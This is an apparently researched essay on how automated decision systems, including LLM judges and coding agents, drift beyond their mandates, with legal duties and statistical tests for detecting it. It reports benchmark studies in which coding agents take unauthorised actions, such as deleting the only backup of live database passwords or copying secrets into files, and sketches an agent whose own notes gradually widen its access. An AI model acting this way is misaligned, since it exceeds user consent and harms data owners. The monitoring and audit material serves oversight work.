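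Many organisations now use language models to do this kind of grading. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) points to a problem in these models that is the opposite of human drift. The researchers gave 13 models a safety policy, asked them to judge whether users' requests were safe, and then changed the policy. One new version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help.

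In a set of 779 examples in four languages, more than 15% of the AI judges' verdicts should have changed under the new policies, but only about 5% did. The judges also did about as well with no policy as with the original one. They had apparently been applying a standard from their training that happened to match the original policy.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with that training. Most of them correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the revised definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the verdicts changed more than twice as often, though still not as often as they should have. This suggests that the judges could interpret the new definitions but had trouble applying them to the word "unsafe".

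The study also tested whether explaining the regional slang or local events in a request changed the judges' verdicts. The judges kept their verdict in over 70% of cases. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the explanation did not change the correct answer and many of the first verdicts were already right. Explanations helped more when a request contained terms from after July 2024, which most of the models had probably not seen in training. For these requests, the judges' average accuracy score rose by about 10%.

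In a benefits office, this rigidity makes a model less likely to loosen its standard when somebody adds a sentence of background. But if the council decides that gifts from relatives no longer count as income, and the office adds this to the prompt, the model may keep counting them. This risk may be lower than in the study, since developers train models much more intensively on safety than on the definition of income. A new model can also apply a different standard, so switching supplier may change the criterion even if the office copies the prompt word for word.

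Alloula and colleagues had the models judge each request separately, so their study does not show whether a language model would widen a category as clear examples became rare. A model that starts afresh with each claim has no earlier claims to compare it with. The effect could arise if the office put hundreds of claims into one conversation, gave the model its latest decisions as examples, or retrained it on its own verdicts. Researchers could test this directly by presenting the 240 research proposals in one conversation where the share of unethical proposals stays constant and in another where it falls, then comparing the verdicts on the ambiguous ones. If the model drifts and the office uses it to monitor another system, the office also has to work out which of the two has changed.

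### Agents that work out their own limits

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, have to interpret a different kind of unwritten rule. Users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent has to infer it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent assumes it has more permission than the user gave.

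In one test, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup that contains the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running on Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary test of coding ability would have counted this as a success because the agent completed the task.

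Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it and it changes something or reads sensitive data. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios that test for such actions. They ran it on four agent products with six models, for about 7,500 runs, and used a fixed set of rules to check the record of each run for forbidden actions. A person rechecked 50 of the runs and found that the rules had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of their flags were wrong.

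In a smaller experiment on how much a written limit helps, Qu and colleagues prepared 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except that only one stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the statement was included, but overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) when it was left out. Leaving it out also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

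These figures overstate the typical effect, because the researchers hand-picked the 76 scenarios. In the full benchmark, which also varied the phrasing, the files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Another result was also unstable, dropping from 21.1% to 6.6% when the researchers repeated the condition with a different random seed.

The result still suggests that a mandate's limits should be stated in the request itself. The county council's limits are in its minutes, and a caseworker may remember them from a training day, but an agent that receives only "check this tenant's income" has to guess whether this includes her bank account. Adding the limits to the request takes little effort and seems to help, though it can't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Qu and colleagues also regard stating the limits as a problem for testing, because an agent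 that only matches its actions against a list hasn't shown that it can infer the limits itself.

### A higher rate in the follow-up

The same group then built a tool that searches for scenarios in which agents overstep. In *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they tested four agent products with five models, and 19.51% of the 10,000 runs involved an overeager action. In one scenario, the user asked only for help moving an old database to a new format. All four agents copied live passwords into files when they could have referred to the passwords by name.

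The 19.51% figure measures how often this method can provoke overstepping, not how often agents overstep in ordinary tasks. Qu and colleagues explain that the tool used part of its budget on the kinds of scenario that had already worked best, and that it added small nudges to the requests or files. It also counted any file the agent added or deleted without being asked, even if the user would not have minded.

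The choice of method matters a great deal, as the results for one model in both benchmarks show:

| Agent product, running on Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager runs in *Overeager Coding Agents* | Overeager runs in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands went from the best result in the first study to the worst in the second. The first paper had attributed its low rate to a design that asks the user before continuing. The broader definition and the targeted search may explain much of the reversal, and the two studies also set up the agents differently. Both found that the product around the model, which controls the tools and the requests for permission, made more difference than the model. But they disagree so much about which product is safest that neither ranking is a good basis for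 choosing one. Developers have since released newer models, so the rates may be out of date.

### One overstep or a trend

Neither benchmark measures widening. An agent that oversteps in 10% of its tasks both this year and next exceeds what its user intended, but it does not overstep more than before. To show widening, researchers would have to follow the same agent over many tasks and find that it oversteps more often or more seriously. Both benchmarks instead start each run with a prepared set of files, so an agent's actions in one scenario cannot influence the next.

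Outside such tests, one run may affect the next, because some agents save notes between tasks and many read a file of standing instructions before they start. Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to check a tenant's wages, and it opens her bank statements because the payslips are incomplete. Nobody objects, and the agent writes in its notes that bank statements are a good source when payslips are missing. The next time, it reads the note as part of its instructions and goes straight to the bank statements. It may then add to its notes that transfers from relatives often explain the gaps, and begin to look into the relatives.

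Each of these notes would be true and useful, and each would make the next step look like normal practice. This is stepwise comparison again, except that the agent itself writes the version it will later judge its conduct against. To measure the effect, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same series of tasks, let only one keep its notes, and compare what each copy opens and changes by the end. They would also need to repeat the series several times, since results that vary as much as 6.6% and 21.1% could easily look like a trend.

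## Records and legal duties that make the total change visible

An agent's notes from earlier tasks become part of its criteria, so an office that overwrites them destroys evidence of how its practice changed. The same is true of an old prompt, a replaced model or last year's staff manual. To measure how far a system has moved from its mandate, an auditor needs:

- the mandate, meaning the council's resolution and the first version of the software that staff put into use, since a resolution rarely settles every detail
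- every later version of the criteria, including code, model, prompt, cut-off and staff guidance, with the dates it was in force
- the name of whoever approved each change, the authority they relied on and the reason they gave
- for each decision, the reason the office recorded, the version it used and the data as they stood that day

A model is hard to preserve if a supplier runs it, because the supplier can replace it without changing its name. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* addresses part of this problem. Federal departments that use proprietary software must obtain and keep every released version. The government must also retain the right to test those versions and let outsiders audit them.

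Keeping every tenant's full data for ten years would itself be an intrusion. The office could keep full data for a random sample of claims, and only the reason and version number for the rest.

### A register for the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office made four of its extensions over about two years and entered each in a register. Each year, it receives 40,000 new claims, and another 20,000 tenants renew existing ones.

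| Date | Change | Approved by | Reason | Effect of this change | Difference from the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Cut-off lowered from 80 to 75 | Benefits manager | Two new caseworkers have time for more checks | 1,000 more flags a year | 3,000 flags instead of 2,000 |
| January 2024 | Bank deposits added | Benefits manager | Payroll reports arrive three months late | 300 more flags a year | 3,300 flags instead of 2,000; new data |
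| September 2024 | Renewals included | Head of housing | Wages often change after the first claim | 1,650 more flags a year | 4,950 flags instead of 2,000; new data; new group of tenants |
| May 2025 | Payment stops until the check ends | Benefits manager | Recovering overpaid money later is slow | No more flags | As above, and 4,950 tenants a year lose payments during a check instead of none |

The harm done by the last change depends on the three changes before it, because stopping payments under the original criteria would have affected 2,000 tenants. If the office had stopped payments first, each later entry would have recorded how many more tenants would lose their rent payments, and somebody might have objected. The effect recorded for a single change therefore depends on the order of the changes, but the difference from the mandate is the same in any order.

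The register also shows that a manager approved stopping payments, a decision that belonged with the council or the legislature. To fill in the last column, the office has to run the council's version of the criteria and the current one on the same year's claims, so that a population shift isn't counted as a change in the criteria. The register still won't show whether a clerk ticks "income unclear" more readily than before.

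### Duties that depend on a significant change

Few laws require anything like the last column. Several do require a review when a system changes, and they differ in what triggers the review and what the reviewer compares:

| Duty | What triggers a review | What the system is compared with | Are changes added up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A change in function or scope, or a scheduled date | A risk questionnaire | Indirectly, because each review scores the whole system |
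| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | The version last assessed | Not expressly |
| US plans for changes to medical AI | A significant change outside the approved plan | The authorised device | Yes, in advance, for planned changes |
| EU data protection law | A new purpose for existing data | The purpose at collection | No, but each new purpose is compared with the original one |
| UK algorithm register | None; bodies publish and update records | Nothing | No |

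Canada's directive covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide alone, so it would apply to a federal version of the fraud flag. Before using such a system, a department must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) required an update only when a system's function or scope changed. The later text adds scheduled reviews, at intervals each department chooses. These are more useful against small steps because they don't depend on anyone judging a single change to be large.

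The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a new group of clients as a significant modification, so extending the system to renewals would require a new assessment. Routine maintenance does not count, and neither does retraining that leaves the system's functioning largely the same. The guide's examples do not include a lower cut-off or a harsher consequence, though its general wording could cover both. It has no rule for adding up a series of minor retrainings.

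A new assessment reflects earlier changes because it scores the system as it now stands. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored places the system on one of four levels. Level II runs from 26% to 50%, so a system's score can almost double, from 44 points to 84, without changing its level. Under the 2023 text, a system needs approval from the department's most senior official and a human to make the final decision only when it reaches Level III, so this increase would not require a new approval.

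Poor records can lower the score, because a department that doesn't know the answer to a question is told to choose the option with the fewest points. Old scores are also hard to compare with new ones because officials have revised both the questions and the scoring over the years, as Kaye (2024) explains in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. An auditor should therefore rescore the original system on the current questionnaire.

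Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider, usually the developer, describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either alters this purpose or affects compliance with the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The provider must then have the system reassessed, though for many systems it can do this itself. The reference is the assessed version, so comparing each update only with the previous one is not enough. But the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't require providers to add up smaller ones.

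A provider can also make later extensions easier by describing the purpose broadly. The description "detecting irregularities in benefit claims", for example, covers undeclared partners as well as undeclared wages. Providers of general-purpose AI have a reason to be more specific, because under draft European Commission guidance, described in Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they must consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documents, marketing and contracts to avoid the stricter duties. An auditor could use those exclusions as a written baseline.

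The Act requires technical documents to describe relevant changes over a system's lifetime, and providers must keep these documents for ten years. They must keep automatic logs for at least six months. An auditor could therefore learn that a provider changed the model three years ago, but might have no record of the old model's decisions.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The duties for AI built into regulated products are postponed until 2028.

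According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already in use by the deadline generally have to comply only after a significant change to their design, though public authorities have a separate final deadline. A lender with an old credit model therefore has a reason to make many small changes instead of one large redesign.

### Duties that go back to the starting point

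The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) ties personal data to the purpose for which an organisation collected them. To use the data for another purpose without consent or a specific law, the organisation must judge whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for people and any safeguards. It must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it.

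Under this test, an office can't justify a fourth purpose by its similarity to the third. But the office applies the test to itself, and it can restart the comparison for future tenants by printing a broader purpose on the claim form. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 75 doesn't trigger the test, because the purpose stays the same.

Lawmakers can also authorise a new use directly. The AI Omnibus extended the GDPR's legal basis for certain data processing that detects bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may help auditors, who often need sensitive data such as ethnicity to check whether a flag with widened criteria affects one group more than others.

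In the US, makers of medical AI can have future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which is the subject of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they will have, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a separate application for each. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

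The FDA therefore considers the total change before the first modification is made. When Congress authorised these plans in 2022, it also prevented one form of predicate creep. A later device can use only the originally cleared version as its predicate, not a version changed under the plan.

The county council could copy the idea by approving in advance cut-offs between 75 and 85 and yearly retraining with a set test, and requiring a vote on any other change. Such a plan can include only the changes somebody foresaw. If the council makes it broad enough to cover surprises, it approves changes it hasn't examined.

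### Publishing the current version

The UK has a public register based on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires public bodies in scope to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions with a public impact, or to show how they plan to do so. Using such a tool triggers the obligation, regardless of the size of any change.

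The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (May 2025) still listed completing the records as a task for the following year. By March 2026 the service had evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. But readers could understand and trust a record without being able to tell how the tool has changed.

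People can detect widening from a record of the current tool only if they kept the earlier records. Dated records could have shown when the Home Office's sham-marriage tool went from eight criteria to six, even if they did not list the criteria. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* explains how to decide what information may be exempt.

### China's closed list

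China has tried to limit the spread of penalties in its social credit system by allowing public bodies to use only those on a closed national list. The system is a collection of government records and blacklists rather than a single score for every citizen. Its main purpose became enforcing existing laws, according to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2021). *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identified 273 blacklists across China's provinces before the first national list, along with 154 "redlists" of people and firms to reward.

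In December 2020 China's central government ordered officials to define the scope of the social credit system more precisely. It also told them to "firmly prevent improper application and even abuse", according to a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford project. Oxford Analytica's *China will reform social credit for tighter discipline* reports that blacklists without a basis in central laws, regulations or policies were to be abolished.

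The Chinese government now limits the data and the penalties. Public bodies may put information into credit records only if it falls into one of the 13 categories in the National Development and Reform Commission's *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025 年版）* (2025), or if a law or central policy allows it. The 2022 edition had 12 categories, according to China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System*. The catalogue does not bind private organisations.

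The first list of penalties was the National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2021年版）* (2021). Departments could not add penalties on the grounds that the existing ones were too weak, extend them to more people or make them harsher. Central laws and policies could still create new penalties, and local regulations could add some that applied only locally. The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025) is a later edition, and the two differ considerably:

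| | 2021 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Types of penalty | 14 | 14 |
| Entries under bans from a market or industry | 40 | 79 |
| Groups who can be barred from leaving the country | 6 | 9 |
| Blacklist for dairy companies | Dairy companies only | Replaced by one for food companies |
| Blacklist in rehabilitation for disabled children | Providers and their staff | Families receiving help as well |
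| Ban on going beyond the list | All penalties by public bodies | Only penalties that reduce rights or add duties |

The number of types stayed constant, so it doesn't show these changes, but the number of entries isn't a reliable measure either. Some new entries come from new laws, such as a 2022 law against telecoms fraud. Others record penalties that already existed, including a permanent ban from direct selling under a 2005 regulation. A ban on property developers raising money through trusts is no longer on the list.

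The narrower ban on going beyond the list is more worrying, because it depends on what counts as reducing someone's rights. The 2025 edition places the loss of "preferential policies" among measures that don't reduce rights. This category includes barring someone who gave false information from buying or renting subsidised housing, which a tenant would probably consider a loss of rights.

The government has also found new uses for the system. In March 2025, China's State Council announced a guideline to integrate social credit into all aspects of social and economic development. That September, the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing Expands Scope of Specialized Credit Reports* (2025) that the city's credit reports would cover 45 sectors, three more than before. This expansion helps businesses because a company can use one report in place of multiple compliance certificates.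 It also makes a bad record matter in more situations without adding a penalty to the list.

Publishing each edition makes the growth easier to trace than it was with hundreds of separate local lists. The editions don't show how often officials impose the penalties or whether they obey the limits. The count by Engelmann and colleagues predates the national list, so it can't show whether the reform reduced the number of blacklists.

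### Expiry dates, closed lists and a cap on total change

An expiry date forces a review even if no single change was large enough to trigger one. In France, Parliament mostly extended such dates. China's lists also expire. The 2025 editions of the catalogue and the penalty list were due to last two years, but GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026) reports that new editions replaced them after about thirteen months. The new penalty list again has 14 types.

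Reviews take staff time, and a missed deadline can shut down a useful system. The council could reduce that risk by letting only the changes expire while the mandate stays in force. If it did not vote in time, the cut-off would return to 80, renewals would no longer be covered, and payments would continue during checks. This works only if the office can still run the first version of the system.

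A closed list suits purposes, data sources and consequences, which can't easily be expressed as percentages. Anyone can check whether it includes stopping payments. But the office has to wait for permission to use something better. If the tax office began to offer daily wage reports that would clear many honest tenants, the benefits office could not use them until the council added them to the list. To avoid such delays, officials will be tempted to write broad entries such as "other income data", which defeats the purpose of the list.

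For anything the office can count, the council could cap the total change from the mandate and require full reauthorisation above the cap. The cap should apply to the number of claims that the current version treats differently from the mandate, because additions and removals cancel out in the total number of flags. Suppose the cap is 20% of the original 2,000 flags, or 400 claims, and each revision removes 100 flags and adds 100 others. Two revisions would reach the cap, and the third would need a vote.

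Such a cap delays corrections to the mandate itself, but not corrections that bring the system back towards its mandate, since those reduce the difference. Suppose the original software counted holiday pay twice, and fixing this would remove 600 of the 2,000 flags a year. The fix would exceed the cap and need a vote. If the council meets every three months, up to 150 more tenants could be wrongly flagged before it votes. Strict approval policies also held back good updates in the simulations of medical software.

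The council could let the manager make urgent corrections immediately, on the condition that they lapse unless the council confirms them at its next meeting. In a system that flags possible fraud, the council could limit this exception to changes that remove flags, at the risk of missing some fraud. The same exception would be dangerous in a system that selects people for help, because someone removed from the selection could lose their home.

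The council could combine the three remedies by using a closed list for purposes, data and consequences, a cap on the number of claims treated differently, and an expiry date to force a review of anything the other two miss. This much work would be reasonable for software that can stop someone's rent, but too much for software that sorts the office's post.

If each reauthorisation resets the mandate, four votes that each allow 20% more flags would more than double the total. The register therefore needs a column that shows the difference from the first mandate and that no later vote can reset.

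## Tests on cases and outcomes that reveal slow widening

A register contains only the changes that someone recorded. An auditor has to test the system itself to find unrecorded changes and to measure the combined effect of all the changes. Most offices already compare each quarter's figures with the previous quarter's, but that comparison is badly suited to detecting slow widening.

Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 claims a quarter and makes one of its 5% revisions each quarter. The flagged share rises from 5% to 5.25%, then to 5.51%, and reaches 9.9% after fourteen quarters. The share would also vary a little under an unchanged rule, because different tenants claim each quarter. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For the difference between two quarters with flagged shares p and q and n claims each, it is:

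SE = √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

For the first revision, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0525 × 0.9475) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. The share rose by 0.25 points, or 0.8 standard errors.

| Comparison | Rise in flagged share | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 with the baseline | 0.25 points | 0.31 points | 0.8 |
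| Quarter 14 with quarter 13 | 0.47 points | 0.42 points | 1.1 |
| Quarter 14 with the baseline | 4.90 points | 0.37 points | 13 |

Analysts often investigate a difference of two standard errors. The quarterly comparison would exceed that threshold about twice in the fourteen quarters, and the next quarter would usually look normal again. A stable system would exceed it a little less than once, so two isolated alarms would be weak evidence of widening. The comparison with the baseline would typically exceed three standard errors by the fourth quarter.

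A difference of 13 standard errors rules out chance, but it can't tell widening from a population shift.

### Running old versions on the same cases

Replay means running every archived version of the criteria on one fixed set of reference cases and counting the decisions that change. A population shift can't explain any of the differences, because the cases are identical. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026), a study of how rewording affects a model's decisions, uses the flip rate for this kind of comparison:

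flip rate = cases that two versions decide differently / all cases

The flip rate can be calculated without knowing which decision was right, so the benefits office can use it even though it never learns the truth about tenants it doesn't check.

Take again the case in which each revision removes 100 flags and adds 100 others. If the office keeps its 40,000 claims from the first year as reference cases, and no claim ever changes back, replay gives these counts:

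| Version | Flags | Flips against the previous version | Flips against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | – | – |
| After 1 revision | 2,000 | 200 (0.5%) | 200 (0.5%) |
| After 7 revisions | 2,000 | 200 (0.5%) | 1,400 (3.5%) |
| After 14 revisions | 2,000 | 200 (0.5%) | 2,800 (7%) |

The office needs both columns of flips. If a later revision restored the original decisions, the flips against the first version would fall towards zero, but the flips against the previous version would still show that the criteria had been unstable. The office should also count added and removed flags separately, because only added flags cover tenants who were not flagged before.

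Accuracy scores, like totals, can hide flips. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examined a question-answering system before and after a change to its collection of documents. In one set of questions, 40 answers changed in a consistent way. For 35 of those questions, no answer matched the expected wording before or after, so the changes did not affect the exact-match score.

The same version of a language model may also give different verdicts on the same claim, so the office should run each version several times. A difference between two versions is meaningful only if verdicts differ more often between the versions than between runs of either one.

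Replaying a large random sample of claims, with extra cases from small groups that the sample might otherwise miss, is safer than replaying only the claims most likely to flip. Replaying only those claims would take less work, but nobody knows how to pick them reliably. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates of openly available language models and looked for signs that a correct answer would turn into a wrong one. The best sign depended on the task, and none worked best across all the updates.

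Replaying the software doesn't test whether the staff have changed how they work. To find out whether clerks now tick "income unclear" more readily, the office could remove the ticks from old claim forms, mix the forms into the clerks' current work, and compare the new ticks with the originals.

### Replays of commercial AI services

Researchers have used fixed sets of test cases to detect changes in several AI services. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compared the first and fifth versions of a classifier from Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, on the same test sentences. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated different groups more equally. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of commercial AI services' predictions on the same inputs over time, recorded changes in accuracy within six months.

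Such changes can invalidate comparisons that rely on old scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the output of language models in a well-known benchmark with a recent version of Perspective, and the models' ranking changed. An office can repeat this exercise only if it keeps the cases as well as the old scores.

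The closest thing to a regular audit is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It checks which subjects language models refuse to write about. The researchers chose 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and used the same version of each throughout, so that later edits could not affect the results. Every two weeks, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the articles, and counted the refusals.

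GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the articles and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, which matched a change that OpenAI had announced. The results also revealed unannounced changes. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most ten articles, so this is at most four more refusals.

In September, refusals of articles about abortion rose too, and Dai and colleagues repeated some of the requests 100 times to check whether the rise was due to chance. GPT-4.1 refused the main article on abortion outright 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. It refused an article on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the regular check, which makes each request only once, had recorded no refusal. A single run can therefore miss a decision that a model makes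 three times out of four. The repetitions all came after the suspected change, so they can't show how often the model would have refused before it.

### How much of a rise comes from the criteria

The flagged share in the benefits office rose from 5% to 9.9%. To find out how much of the rise comes from the criteria, an auditor can run the first version on this year's claims. Suppose it flags 6.1% of them. The rise then splits into two parts:

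- changed cases: 6.1% − 5% = 1.1 points
- changed criteria: 9.9% − 6.1% = 3.8 points

The old rule would have flagged somewhat more tenants this year anyway, perhaps because a warehouse closed. The office's changes account for the other 3.8 points, more than three quarters of the rise.

The auditor could instead have run the current version on the first year's claims. Suppose it flags 8.2% of those. The criteria then account for 3.2 points of the rise (8.2 − 5) and the cases for 1.7 (9.9 − 8.2). Both calculations are correct, but they differ by 0.6 points because part of the rise occurs only when the criteria and the cases both change. For example, a check on bank deposits flags more claims once more tenants have irregular pay.

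Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study differences such as the gender pay gap. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found that the choice of starting point can reverse the conclusion. They compared the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive care patients. With a simple linear model, at least one of the decomposition's two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant in only 2. With a more complex model, the sign changed in 76 subsets, and the reversal was significant in 19.

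Quintero and colleagues had to estimate the relationship between patients' condition and death, whereas the benefits office can run its actual rules. But they showed that reversals aren't due only to small samples or badly fitting models. They recommend reporting both calculations, and the office should do the same. If the criteria account for most of the rise in both, as they do here, the order doesn't matter much.

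The auditor also has to know how much turnover is normal, because a list of names can change a good deal without anyone widening the criteria. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) rebuilt a pool of health-care providers eligible for fraud review as it would have looked in three successive quarters. Of the providers in the pool in late 2025, 18.2% had dropped out a quarter later, and 9.2% dropped out in the quarter after that. The study attributes such movement to possible changes in the providers' behaviour, in the population or in the procedures covered.

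### Tests that run all the time

A full replay takes work, so an office might do one a year. Between replays, it can watch its figures with a test that adds up small differences over time. The oldest common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the difference between this quarter's share and the baseline, in standard errors. The allowance k, often 0.5, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, often 5.

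Suppose the office makes a single revision, which raises the flagged share to 5.25%, and then stops. Each quarter's share is now about 1.15 standard errors above the baseline, so the sum grows by about 0.65 a quarter and passes 5 in roughly the eighth quarter. An analyst who looked at each quarter separately, with an alarm at three standard errors, would have about a 3% chance of noticing the change in any given quarter. If the office kept revising, the sum would typically pass 5 in the third quarter. A stable system would trigger a false alarm about once in 900 quarters.

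False alarms are a bigger problem for ordinary significance tests, because these tests are designed for a single look at a sample whose size was chosen in advance. As Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working*, anyone who keeps repeating such a test will eventually get a false alarm, even if the model is stable.

Anytime-valid tests avoid this. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which uses them to monitor posts on Reddit, defines them as tests whose chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even with endless data. Many of them work like a series of bets. Suppose an auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the office now flags 7% of claims, not 5%:

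1. Each flagged claim multiplies the stake by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4.
2. Each unflagged claim multiplies it by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.979.
3. If the true share is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain anything.
4. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks.

If the true share is 7%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 800 claims, or roughly a week's work for the office. But the bet tends to lose money when the true share is below about 5.9%, so it would probably miss the office's first three revisions. Auditors can address this by spreading the stake over many possible shares.

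A related test can check whether a score still means the same thing. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, followed models that predict which American home loans borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model may predict far too few early repayments but still rank loans by their likelihood of early repayment as accurately as before. Xu therefore took the number of early repayments each month as given and tested only how well the models predicted which loans would be repaid early.

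Xu left one of the models as it was in 2015 and retrained another every January. The link between score and early repayment weakened for the unchanged model, triggering an alarm in April 2018, and strengthened for the retrained one, triggering an alarm in August 2019. A cut-off of 80 can therefore change in meaning whether or not anyone retrains the model. But most of the monthly variation in the retrained model's accuracy can be explained without a change in the link. Simulations with a constant link reproduced 78% of the variation in the earlier period and 70% in the later one, though both estimates are rough.

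The guarantee against false alarms also depends on assumptions about the data. A common one is that the order of the cases carries no information if nothing has changed. Benefit claims probably violate this assumption, since students tend to claim at one time of year and seasonal workers at another.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested how much this matters with a monitor attached to a forecasting system. On artificial data that met the assumption, at most 1 run in 60 gave an alarm. On five real data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use, all 135 runs gave an alarm, although the guarantee would have allowed only about 7 false alarms. Some of the real streams may have changed, but when the monitor used scores from the forecasting system itself, it also gave alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data that did not change.

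Han and Qu recommend checking a monitor on stable data before relying on its guarantee. The benefits office could do this by running one fixed version of its software on several past years of claims. Any alarm would come from the claims, since the rule stayed the same. The office could also run the first version alongside the current one and monitor how often they disagree, which removes much of the seasonal effect. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), nobody had yet applied anytime-valid methods to assessing evidence for governance.

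### Whether the system or its judge has changed

Many companies have a language model grade their AI product's answers and investigate when the average grade falls. But grades can also fall because the grading model's supplier updated it, even if the product is as good as before. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the product or the grading model changed.

Li's method adds a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already graded. After every five new answers, the judge also grades one of these, and a betting test tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Because the 200 answers stay the same, changes in the product can't affect that gap, so any change in it must come from the judge.

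A second test checks for falling grades on new answers. If only this test raises an alarm, the method attributes the fall to the product. If both tests do, it attributes the fall to the judge, provided that the alarm from the fixed set comes first or follows within a set number of answers. The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the grades of new answers, sometimes before the fixed set has produced enough evidence for an alarm.

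Li tried this on two collections, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and there were 60 runs for each condition:

| What changed | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Judge replaced by a newer, more lenient model | Blamed the judge in 60 of 60 | Blamed the judge in 50 of 60, missed 10 |
| Judge given stricter instructions | Blamed the judge in 57 of 60 | Blamed the judge in 60 of 60 |
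| Stricter judge and worse product | Blamed the judge in 53 of 60 | Blamed the judge in 60 of 60 |
| Worse product only | Blamed the product in 41 of 60 | Blamed the product in 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | False alarm in 2 of 60 | False alarm in 2 of 60 |

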